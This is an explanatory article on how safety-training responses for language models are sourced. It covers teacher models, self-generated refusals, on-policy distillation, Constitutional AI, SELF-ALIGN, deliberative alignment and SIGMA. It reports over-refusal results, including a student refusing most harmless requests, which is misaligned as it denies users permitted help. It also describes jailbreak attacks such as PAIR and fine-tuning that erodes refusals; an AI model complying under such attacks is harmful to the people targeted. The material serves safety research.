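# Self-Generated and Teacher-Written Responses in Safety Training

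## What teacher-written, self-generated and on-policy safety responses are

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of documents. Developers mostly do it by pairing requests with the responses they want and adjusting the model until it tends to respond that way. Human writers supplied these responses at first. Now a stronger model often writes them, or developers collect them from the model they are training, either once in advance or continually as the model changes.

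Suppose a user asks a model to "Write a text message that gets my grandmother to tell me her bank PIN." A large model might refuse like this (both excerpts are invented): "I can't help obtain someone's PIN by deception, since it would expose her to theft. If you manage her money with her agreement, her bank can arrange third-party access." A small reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, might reach the same decision this way: "Okay, so the user wants grandma's PIN. Hmm, that's tricking her. I should say no. Sorry, I can't write that. Maybe go to the bank with her?"

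Both responses refuse, so a developer who cared only about the decision would accept either. But the small model would almost never produce the large model's response by itself, so training on that response teaches it the large model's vocabulary and order of argument along with the refusal. Much of the research on this subject concerns whether learning these extra features does damage.

The *student* is the model in training, and the *teacher* is the model that supplies the responses or probabilities the student learns from. The teacher may be a separate, stronger model or a copy of the student with extra instructions in its prompt. *Teacher-written data* means safety responses from a different, usually stronger, model. *Self-generated data* means safety responses from the student itself, usually from a frozen copy saved before training.

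### How a response becomes training

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *supervised fine-tuning*, training adjusts the student's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each token of a finished response more probable given everything before it. Training minimizes −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), where x is the request, y₍<t₎ is the response so far and yₜ is the next token. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this sum counts the few tokens that decide between refusing and complying no more heavily than any other token.

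*Preference training* uses two responses to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the other. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, argues that the useful signal comes mainly from the contrast between the two responses. A pair can therefore help even where fine-tuning on the chosen response alone would not.

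*Distillation* is training a student model on a teacher model's output. The student can train on the teacher's text alone, which is supervised fine-tuning on teacher-written data, or on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information. For example, if the teacher gives "I" a 90% chance of opening the reply and "Sure" a 10% chance, the text contains only the word the teacher produced, while the probabilities also show how likely the other word was.

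### Who wrote it, and when

Discussions of safety data often conflate who wrote a response with whether developers sampled it before training or sampled it during training from the student's current weights. Training is *on-policy* when the responses come from the current student, and *off-policy* when it uses fixed responses that the current student did not produce. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a model's behavior.

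Self-generated responses may not stay on-policy during training. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) collect refusals once from a frozen copy of the student, then fine-tune the student on them. The refusals are close to the student's own output at first, but they stay fixed while the student changes. Lee, Park and colleagues list this drift among the limitations of their method. Fu and colleagues make the same distinction when they look for causes of lost reasoning ability. They consider both text that is foreign to the student and training on fixed text, even if the student wrote it, as possible causes.

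*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) classifies even responses from an earlier version of the student as off-policy for the current version. Having the teacher score an old response again updates the feedback, but the response remains off-policy. Combining the two questions gives five main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes the response | When | What the student learns from |
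|---|---|---|---|
| External teacher | A different, usually stronger, model | Once, before training | The teacher's text |
| Teacher text in the student's words | The student, with the teacher's answer in view | Once, before training | The rewritten text |
| Fixed self-generated data | A frozen copy of the student | Once, before training | The copy's text, usually after filtering |
| On-policy self-distillation | The current student | Throughout training | Token probabilities from a copy of the student that sees extra instructions |
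| On-policy distillation from an external teacher | The current student | Throughout training | Token probabilities from a different model |

*Olmo 3* describes a full-scale training run that used an external teacher. To train the reasoning models, the developers reused safety requests from an earlier project and had DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model from another company, write the reasoning and replies.

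Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the rewriting method in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They show the student a reference answer and ask it to write its own response with that answer as a guide. For mathematics, they keep the reference answer if the rewrite changes the final result. They trained on ordinary tasks such as arithmetic and code, and treated safety as something the student already had and might lose. Lee and colleagues object that the method needs a safe reference answer, which harmful requests do not come with. A newer variant, in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to train a rewriting model. It rewards text to which the model awaiting fine-tuning assigns a higher probability, so it does not target refusals either.

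Fixed self-generated data is hard to collect for safety training because a student that needs the training will often comply with harmful requests. Lee and colleagues therefore put an instruction before each request, telling the frozen copy that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. A *safety filter*, a classifier such as Llama Guard, then keeps only the responses it classifies as safe. The student trains on these refusals paired with the original requests, without the instruction. Training a model to give the same responses without a helpful instruction that it gave with one is called *context distillation*.

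*On-policy self-distillation* applies the same idea to probabilities. The student answers the bare request. A copy of it reads the same request with the hidden instruction added, follows the student's answer token by token, and supplies its own probabilities for each next token. In the version by Fu and colleagues, the copy stays frozen at the student's starting point and sees one kind of instruction for harmful requests and another, which encourages help, for harmless ones. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), the hidden text is a written safety policy. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation as an attempt to combine the strengths of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning gives guidance at every token, but on text that the student did not produce. Reinforcement learning uses the student's own text, but typically gives one reward for the whole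 response, which does not show where it went wrong.

An external teacher can do the scoring instead, and it need not be the stronger model. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is a small model whose developers built safety into its pretraining, and some of the students are larger and more capable. If the two models tokenize text differently, the trainers must first align their vocabularies. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) falls between the two on-policy rows of the table. Its student is a model that has lost its safety to an attack. The teacher for harmful requests is the original model from before the attack, and the teacher for ordinary tasks is the damaged model itself, which preserves the skills it has picked up since.

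Self-generated responses are limited to refusals that the student can already produce, with or without a hidden instruction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail on a model with no earlier safety training. An external teacher can supply judgment that the student lacks. Whether this outweighs the benefits of self-generated responses depends partly on the student, which is one reason experiments on different models can give different results.

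### Measuring how far a response lies from the student

*KL divergence* (for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. For distributions P and Q over possible next tokens v, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) ).

Suppose a reply can start only with "Sure" or "I". The student gives these probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. D depends on the order of the two distributions, so with natural logarithms, D(teacher ‖ student) is about 1.15 and D(student ‖ teacher) is about 1.36.

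Forward KL, which puts the teacher first, penalizes the student most for giving low probability to tokens the teacher favors. Reverse KL, which puts the student first, penalizes it for giving probability to tokens the teacher gives low probability. *PolicyAlign* argues for reverse KL on the grounds that safety training needs to stop the student from giving any probability to bad responses but does not need to cover every good refusal. For on-policy training, Shang and colleagues also use reverse KL, Liu and colleagues use forward KL, and Fu and colleagues use an equal mixture of the two.

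*Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a finished text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 5 means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The small model in the PIN example would probably give its own refusal a low perplexity and the large model's a higher one. Developers can compute perplexity before any training, using only the text and the student. It is a rougher guide than KL divergence, because bland and repetitive text gets a low perplexity whoever wrote it.

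### Why the source matters

Safety data is a small part of training. According to *Olmo 3*, the 7-billion-parameter model read about 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining. The supervised fine-tuning set for its reasoning version then held 2,268,468 examples, of which 89,642, just under 4%, were safety requests. These were mixed with mathematics, code and chat examples, and other models wrote most of those responses too. The student has hardly any settled style of answering at that point. Lee and colleagues instead add safety examples to finished reasoning models. Responses in a foreign style probably disrupt those models more, so a result from one setting may not carry over to the other.

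Synthetic data, such as model-written responses, is also far cheaper than human data and easier to revise between experiments, according to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In *Lecture 7* of the accompanying course, Lambert adds that synthetic data worked in this late stage of training only once models of about GPT-4's ability existed. This favored external teachers, since a small student model that needed safety training was seldom the most capable model available.

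Later fine-tuning can easily weaken safety training. Developers may adapt a finished model to a task such as mathematics homework using data with no harmful content and no refusals, and the model can then start to comply with requests it used to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports this both for models made safe by supervised fine-tuning and for models made safe by preference training. Shang and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to scale, because safety training with a small dataset and a short run often changes the weights only modestly. Another explanation, which *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarizes from earlier work, is that safety training mostly alters the first few tokens of a response. If that is right, it matters a good deal whether the training responses begin the way the student's own responses would.

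### Harmful responses, lost capability and durability

Researchers compare sources of safety responses by three outcomes. The simplest is how often the trained model still gives harmful responses, usually measured by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that draw a harmful response. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, report a "harmful score", while Yang and colleagues report the complement, a "safe rate". Yang and colleagues judge responses by searching for keywords, while Lee and colleagues use Llama Guard, the same classifier that filters their training data. Llama Guard could therefore miss the same kinds of harmful responses in both training and testing. Lee and colleagues also ran a version with a different filter, WildGuard.

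Safety training can also reduce a model's capability. Huang and colleagues coined the term *safety tax* after they safety-trained several large reasoning models and tested their reasoning before and after. The term now covers any loss of reasoning or general ability that safety training causes, which researchers measure with standard tests in mathematics, science and programming. *Over-refusal*, refusing harmless requests, is a related loss. A model that will not explain how to kill a frozen computer program is less useful even if its mathematics is intact. Researchers test for over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Liu and colleagues report it separately from safety and reasoning, whereas Lee and colleagues average it with three harmful-response rates into a single safety score, which therefore reflects both harmful responses and over-refusal.

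Durability is whether the safe behavior holds up later, both against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) and after further fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, Shang and colleagues measure how much the attack success rate rises after the model is trained further on grade-school math problems. This increase needs to be read alongside the starting rate, because a model that already complied with most harmful requests has little safety left to lose and would show only a small increase.

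## Having a stronger model write the safety responses

Most published safety data for reasoning models comes from an external teacher. *UnsafeChain* (Tomar, Nakov and Wang, 2025) lists ten safety-training projects, and in eight of them an outside model, usually from OpenAI or DeepSeek, wrote the responses. Researchers usually collect harmful requests, have the teacher answer them, discard the bad answers, and fine-tune the student on the rest, often with harmless requests mixed in.

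Three datasets from early 2025 show how much the details matter. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 40,000 examples, *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) one with 1,000, and *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) one with 15,000. All three groups trained "R1-distilled" students, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the output of its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled models reason well for their size but comply with many harmful requests.

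### Building the dataset

Jiang and colleagues drew 50,000 requests from an existing collection, WildJailbreak, with equal numbers of plainly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless counterparts of each. Wang and colleagues started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They also removed requests that closely resembled their test questions, since a student trained on those would look safer than it is.

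The teacher can answer with or without guidance. Jiang and colleagues gave their teacher only the request. Wang and colleagues wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm, such as self-harm and privacy violations, and used GPT-4o to sort the requests into these categories. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the matching policy, and it wrote reasoning that applied the policy, followed by an answer. The student trains on the request, reasoning and answer but not the policy, even when the reasoning refers to it. In one example, the reasoning cites "Section 1" of a harassment policy.

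Policies can also backfire. When Zhang, Zeng and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a set of policies, it sometimes justified answering a harmful request by placing the request in a less strict category. They settled instead on one short instruction telling the model to watch for risks while reasoning, refuse clearly with words such as "sorry" if it found an obvious one, and otherwise do what the user asked.

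The teacher's responses are then filtered. For SafeChain, the teacher wrote five responses to every request, and Llama Guard judged them all. Jiang and colleagues kept a request only if all five responses were safe, then picked one of the five at random. For STAR-1, GPT-4o scored each example out of ten on safety, use of the relevant policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. To keep the mix varied, Wang and colleagues gave each of these a second score, pₛ × p_c, where pₛ is the share of examples from the same source and p_c is the share in the same category. The score is zero if either share is below average. They repeatedly removed the example with the highest second score until 1,000 were left. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues simply dropped any response without an explicit refusal.

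Tomar and colleagues point out that strict filters remove the requests that most often draw unsafe answers. A weak student probably needs those requests most. They therefore looked for requests that a small R1-distilled model answered unsafely, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers to be safe. The resulting dataset of 13,604 training examples beat SafeChain and STAR-1 in 21 of 36 comparisons, a modest lead.

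Including harmless requests in the training data keeps the student from learning to refuse everything. STAR-1 has none, and students trained on it refused too much. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, had DeepSeek-R1 answer them, and kept 915 after filtering. They tested two students on XSTest, a standard test for over-refusal. With the extra data, the average share of its harmless requests that the students answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, counting a partial refusal as half an answer. Their safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

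The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With STAR-1, this takes 40 weight updates, or about 45 minutes on eight workstation GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter student model.

### Reasons for using a teacher

The main reason to have a stronger model write the safety responses is that it can do things the student can't. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 responded safely to 84.7% of the requests in StrongReject, a set of requests that violate typical usage policies. The R1-distilled models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters did so for 19.2% to 46.6% of them.

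Still, the teacher models are not especially safe themselves. The *DeepSeek-R1* technical report (2025) rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 responded safely to only 62.8% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. The safety of teacher-written data therefore depends heavily on the instruction and the filter.

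Later papers disagree about which model wrote SafeChain's responses, and some name DeepSeek-R1. Jiang and colleagues call the teacher "R1-70B", which they list as R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. Tomar and colleagues identify the same model. The difference is important because R1-Distill-Llama-70B responded safely to only 55.3% of StrongReject, a far lower rate than the full DeepSeek-R1's.

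A teacher that is a reasoning model supplies reasoning as well as answers. Older safety datasets consist mostly of short refusals written for chat models, and Zhang, Zeng and colleagues argue that these clash with the way a reasoning model writes. Wang and colleagues tested the effect on safety by deleting the reasoning from STAR-1 but keeping the answers. Without the reasoning, three reasoning students had safety rates 18.5 points lower on average. Three ordinary chat models gained more from the answers alone (14.3 points) than from the full version (10.7 points).

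This complicates another advantage of teacher-written data, that one dataset can serve many students. STAR-1 worked unchanged on five R1-distilled models from two families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But it worked less well on chat models, so reuse seems to work best among students that already write in a similar form.

Teacher-written data is also cheap. Generating SafeChain's responses took roughly 258 million tokens, and Jiang and colleagues put the cost at about $200 in the conference version of their paper.

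### Results of the three datasets

STAR-1 made all of its students much safer. The average safety rate on four tests rose from 35.8% to 90.3% for the smallest student and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the largest. Average reasoning scores fell by 1.1 to 3.0 points for four of the students and rose by 1.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter one.

Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on SafeChain and on STAR-1. It reached a safety rate of 70.6% with all 40,000 SafeChain examples and 93.3% with the 1,000 from STAR-1. They attribute the difference to STAR-1's written policies and strict filter. They have direct evidence for the filter, because training on 1,000 examples from the same pool with an average score of 7.7 out of ten produced a rate of only 83.9%. The evidence for the policies is weaker because the two datasets also differ in other ways. SafeChain had a different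 and less safe teacher, and more than half of its requests are harmless.

Jiang and colleagues instead aimed to improve safety without hurting mathematics and coding. They compared SafeChain with answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same requests, without the long reasoning. Training on the GPT-3.5 answers raised the 7-billion-parameter student's safety score on StrongReject from 36.4% to 95.2%, while SafeChain raised it to 53.4%. But the GPT-3.5 answers also lowered the student's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.3% to 14.5%, while SafeChain left it nearly unchanged at 39.6%. The two datasets differ in both author and format, so this experiment doesn't show which difference caused the drop in coding.

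Even SafeChain's modest gains may not be robust. When Tomar and colleagues repeated the training, the same student's StrongReject score fell from 31.9% to 26.5%. They used a method that needs less compute and trains only a small set of added weights, which may explain part of the gap.

RealSafe-R1 is a borderline case of teacher-written data because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the refusals, but the students had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's output. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues argue that the new data therefore stays within the students' original distribution, which preserves their reasoning. The argument is plausible, but they support it with test scores from before and after training, not with a measure of the distance between distributions, such as KL divergence.

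The average score on five general tests stayed level or rose in all five students, mainly because TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, improved each time. But scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell each time, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. The data improved safety substantially. On StrongReject's plain requests, where a higher score means more harmful compliance, the 32-billion-parameter student's score fell from 0.25 to 0.00. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps revising the request based on the student's replies, it fell from 0.73 to 0.27.

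The training also caused over-refusal, which Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call slight. Full refusals of XSTest's harmless requests rose from 4.8% to 18.8% in the largest student. In the student with 7 billion parameters, they rose from 8.4% to 88.8%, which is not slight. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the absence of harmless requests in the training data.

### Why DeepSeek-R1's safe responses helped little

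Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained students on a teacher's safe responses and got poor results. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and had DeepSeek-R1 answer without any safety instruction. They selected the safe responses with ReasoningShield, a classifier that checks the reasoning as well as the answer. Four students each trained on 1,000 of these responses, plus 100 harmless examples.

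Zhang, Loye and colleagues then asked each student 50 harmful questions in three ways: plainly, in persuasive rewordings, and through PAIR. They repeated the experiment with two other instructions to the teacher, one taken from RealSafe-R1. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent.

| Student | No safety training | No instruction to the teacher | RealSafe-R1 instruction | Improved instruction |
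|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 63.3 | 38.0 | 14.7 | 6.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | 60.0 | 36.0 | 10.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 60.0 | 58.0 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 52.0 | 31.3 | 7.3 | 3.3 |

To find out why the uninstructed responses did so little, they read through the reasoning and identified five faults:

- the reasoning never recognizes that the request is harmful;
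- it recognizes the harm but still weighs whether to answer ("strong vacillation");
- it rejects the harmful core but considers going along with the harmless framing, such as a persona or a story ("weak vacillation");
- it gives away harmful details while discussing the request;
- the answer contradicts the conclusion of the reasoning.

ReasoningShield removed most of these, but the share of responses with weak vacillation doubled, from 33% to 66%. The classifier detects harmful content, and a response that refuses to explain a bomb but offers to write the detective scene anyway doesn't contain any. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained on sets of 250 examples to test whether this fault mattered. Removing the other four faults did not help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45.0% to 21.0%. They argue that a student that learns to comply with part of a harmful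 request becomes more likely to comply with the rest.

Only 6.6% of the responses were free of every fault. Stricter filtering would have discarded most of the data, so they changed the teacher's instruction instead. The improved instruction tells DeepSeek-R1 to refuse at once if the request breaks the rules, without looking for other ways to fulfill it, even if the user presents it as fiction. The answer must begin with "Sorry". As the table shows, the RealSafe-R1 instruction accounts for most of the gain, and the improved one roughly halves what is left.

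With the improved instruction, over-refusal also rose, from at most 2.7% before safety training to between 5.3% and 10.7%. The average reasoning score fell from 47.2% to 41.9% for the Llama student and from 80.0% to 76.6% for Qwen3. Zhang, Loye and colleagues describe reasoning as largely unaffected, which is true only of the two R1-distilled Qwen students.

The choice of teacher mattered less than the instruction. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, wrote reasoning less than half as long as DeepSeek-R1's, and students trained on either were about equally safe. Average reasoning scores rose slightly in two of the students trained on GPT-4o's responses and fell by three to four points in the other two, so the evidence that an unfamiliar style harms reasoning is mixed. Training on one fixed refusal with no reasoning was much worse. It left the smallest student as unsafe as before and cut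 the largest student's score on a standard mathematics test from 92.2% to 52.2%.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues also ran their own tests on the finished 7-billion-parameter students from STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1. Over-refusal was 34.0% and 36.0% respectively, compared with 6.7% for their own student. Part of this lead probably comes from the experiment's design, because their 100 harmless training requests and the 150 different requests they used to measure over-refusal all came from XSTest. The harmless examples clearly matter, though, since over-refusal in their own experiments reached as much as 54.7% without them.

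### The safety tax experiments

The studies above mostly report small losses in reasoning, but Huang and colleagues found much larger ones. Their main student was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training a Qwen chat model to reason. Huang and colleagues tested the chat model, the reasoning model, and the reasoning model after five passes of training on 1,000 safety examples.

They compared two kinds of safety data. One was a sample of SafeChain's plainly harmful requests, with their long, varied reasoning. The other, DirectRefusal, took refusals from an existing dataset and put the same short thought before each one: "I should not answer this question!" In the table, reasoning accuracy is the average score on two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the harmful score is the attack success rate on 1,000 harmful requests.

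| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training made the model better at reasoning and much less safe, and safety training reversed both changes. DirectRefusal removed nearly all harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain halved the harmful score but lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, which contradicts Jiang and colleagues' report that it preserved reasoning.

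Some of the loss may come from the training settings. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and Huang and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵. Zhang, Loye and colleagues got the best balance of safety and reasoning at a tenth of that rate and found that higher rates harmed both, although they tested this only on a 7-billion-parameter student. But the learning rate can't explain why DirectRefusal reduced accuracy more than four times as much as the other dataset, because Huang and colleagues trained on both in the same way.

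DirectRefusal's harmful score also makes it look a little better than it is, because Huang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and a model that refused everything would score zero. One of their sample questions asks for "the f word" in Spanish, which many people would consider harmless. Before safety training, the reasoning model worked out the right word after a long search. After SafeChain training it tried but got the word wrong, and after DirectRefusal training it refused.

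Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models made from the same chat model, using only GPQA. DirectRefusal again lowered accuracy by about 15 points in each. SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8 points without making it any safer. It lowered the R1-distilled student's accuracy by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because SafeChain's text is close to what that student would write anyway, since its teacher came from the same family as the model that wrote SafeChain. But the student's harmful score fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so its accuracy may have dropped so little because the training didn't change the model much.

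## Having the model write its own responses from written principles

A stronger teacher model judges what to refuse and writes the response. A written list of rules can replace much of that judgment, leaving the student model to write the response itself.

This is possible because pretraining data includes a great deal of text about crime, privacy and poisons. The model has usually learned that breaking into an account is illegal, even if it tends to give instructions when a user asks for them. Rules in the prompt steer it toward using that information. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on its responses. This is called context distillation. Lee and colleagues do it with a short instruction to refuse, while the methods below use longer documents, which developers call constitutions, policies or model specifications.

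The approach works only if the model can apply a rule that it doesn't yet follow unprompted.

### Drafting, criticizing and revising

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this method, developed at Anthropic. It replaced human labels of harmful output with a constitution, a list of around ten short principles. The model that writes the responses has been trained on human feedback to be helpful but has had no harmlessness training, so its first answers to harmful requests are usually harmful.

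In one of the developers' examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model drafts a response recommending a fictitious app. The developers then add an instruction, based on one of the principles, to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the draft. The model writes in its critique that the hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. The developers next ask for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model revises its response to advise strongly against the hacking and warn of legal trouble. The training pair consists of the original request and the revision, without the draft, critique or principle.

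The revision has the same format as the draft, so the model can criticize and revise it again. Bai and colleagues pick a principle at random for each round, fine-tune a pretrained model on the final revisions, and then train it further with reinforcement learning.

These responses are only loosely self-generated. They are used to train a pretrained model, but the model that writes them has also had a good deal of training on human judgments of helpfulness.

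### SELF-ALIGN and the Dromedary model

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, tried to do without the helpfulness training as well. Their four-stage method, SELF-ALIGN, turns LLaMA-65b, a Meta model with no training beyond pretraining, into an assistant called Dromedary.

The model begins by writing its own prompts. Sun and colleagues gave it 175 example tasks from an earlier project, and it wrote 267,597 new ones. To make the prompts harder, they also wrote 20 questions of kinds that a model can't answer or is likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events or today's weather. The model proposed new topics for each kind and wrote another 99,121 prompts about them. Sun and colleagues call this red-teaming, which normally means probing a model for harmful behavior, but their 20 questions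 mostly test knowledge. The one closest to wrongdoing is about what to do if you see someone steal from a store.

Next, the model answers the prompts with 16 principles in its context. Under the one labeled "ethical", the assistant should discourage illegal, immoral or harmful activity. Most of the others describe good answers in general. For example, the assistant should admit when it lacks information, ask for clarification if a question is ambiguous, and present both sides of a controversy.

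Five worked examples show how to use the principles. In one, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. The assistant writes an "internal thought" that its information ends in 2021, so the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge apply. It then says it can't predict the answer and names the president in 2021. The principles and examples take up about 1,800 tokens. One of the generated prompts comes next, and the model follows the pattern by writing its own thought and answer. None of the five examples contains a harmful request, so the model has only the wording of the principles to guide it on when to refuse.

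Sun and colleagues filtered out low-quality responses, which left 258,878 prompt-response pairs, about 71% of the prompts. In the third stage, "principle engraving", they fine-tuned the original LLaMA-65b on these pairs without the principles, the examples or the internal thoughts. The engraved model no longer needs the long prompt, and they report that it did better on alignment tests than the original model with the prompt.

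The engraved model often replied too briefly or recited an encyclopedia passage that didn't address the question. In the last stage, Sun and colleagues addressed this by giving it a prompt describing an assistant that writes long, thorough answers, and collected 358,777 responses. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA-65b on these responses, again without the special prompt, to make the final Dromedary.

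People wrote fewer than 300 lines for all of this: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five examples. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from the year before, used about 77,000 human annotations. Dromedary's responses are therefore self-generated in a much stronger sense than those of Constitutional AI, although in the last stage a fine-tuned copy of the student writes them. Sun and colleagues also added 910 examples adapted from another project to teach the model its identity.

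The scores are now only of historical interest because every model compared dates from 2023 or earlier. When tested on picking the better of two replies, Dromedary chose the more harmless one 91% of the time, against 71% for LLaMA-65b and 95% for ChatGPT. With GPT-4 as the judge of open-ended answers, Dromedary beat Alpaca, which was trained on an OpenAI model's output, but lost to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's output. The harmlessness test had only about 50 questions, and it measures whether a model recognizes a good reply, which is easier than writing one. Sun and colleagues show Dromedary declining several harmful requests but don't report an attack success rate.

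The long answers slightly lowered the model's overall score on the same test, from 85% for the engraved model to 83% for the final model, but its harmlessness score stayed the same.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models on its safety rules. The training responses come from a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to be helpful without using any safety data. For each safety request, OpenAI puts the part of its safety specification that covers the request's category in the system prompt. The model reasons about the specification and then answers.

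A judge with access to the same policies scores the responses, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then removes the system prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. The same judge provides the rewards in the reinforcement learning that follows.

Deliberative alignment differs from the earlier methods mainly in that the student also trains on reasoning that refers to the rules. In the wifi example, a Constitutional AI student would see only the request and the warning, while a deliberative alignment student would also see reasoning such as this (invented): "The policy doesn't allow help with getting into a network without permission, so I should refuse." Over many examples, the student learns the content of the policy and how to apply it. SELF-ALIGN has the model write similar thoughts but deletes them before training.

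OpenAI calls the fine-tuning "incremental", which suggests that the student starts out as the model that wrote the responses. If so, the text is fully self-generated, although people wrote the specification and a separate judge selected the responses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the specification contributed.

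One advantage of rules is that developers can change them. For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) kept the procedure but changed the instructions for the model writing the responses (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). It used to decide whether to comply or refuse, and now chooses between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.

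OpenAI's motivating example is a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. Its o3 model gave full specifications when the question was worded neutrally but refused when the same request sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications even for the neutral version and offered safer help. OpenAI didn't need a teacher that already behaved this way, since it could describe the behavior in a prompt. Besides fine-tuning, OpenAI changed the reward in the reinforcement learning stage to r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, so a seriously unsafe answer gets zero reward, however helpful it is.

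The procedure also works with a separate teacher. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the teachers are reasoning models such as Qwen's QwQ-32B, and the students are smaller models that don't reason before answering. For the STAR-1 dataset, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses, also using policies that the student never saw. The term "deliberative alignment" can therefore refer to training on either self-generated or teacher-written data.

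### SIGMA

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the earlier methods by having one model do nearly everything. Qwen 3.6-27B, an open reasoning model, writes the training tasks, the responses and the grades, and then trains on the result. The researchers, at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, supply a model specification with chapters on safety, ethics and helpfulness, adapted mostly from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They also supply 12 subject areas and three sources of danger: malicious users, malicious instructions in outside material, and the model's own misaligned goals.

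The model turns these into pairs of tasks that differ in one important fact. In one pair, the model manages the data of an ecology project and runs faster if it keeps old datasets loaded. A project lead approves an analysis that uses an old dataset. In one version, the lead also lets the model keep the data for later, and in the other, the approval covers only that analysis. The model should keep the data only in the first version. For each task, the model also writes a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria.

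The same model judges whether each pair passes three checks. The rubric must give the sample answers the grades they should get, and it must agree with the specification. The model must also fail at least one criterion on at least one of the two tasks when it answers without the specification, which removes tasks that are too easy. These checks left 7,137 pairs.

The model receives each task with the whole specification in the system prompt and an instruction to cite the relevant clauses in its reasoning, then writes 16 candidate responses. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues keep only those that the model itself judges to fully satisfy the specification, and choose the one with the best rubric score. They drop the task if no candidate qualifies. The model then trains on the task, reasoning and response, with the specification removed.

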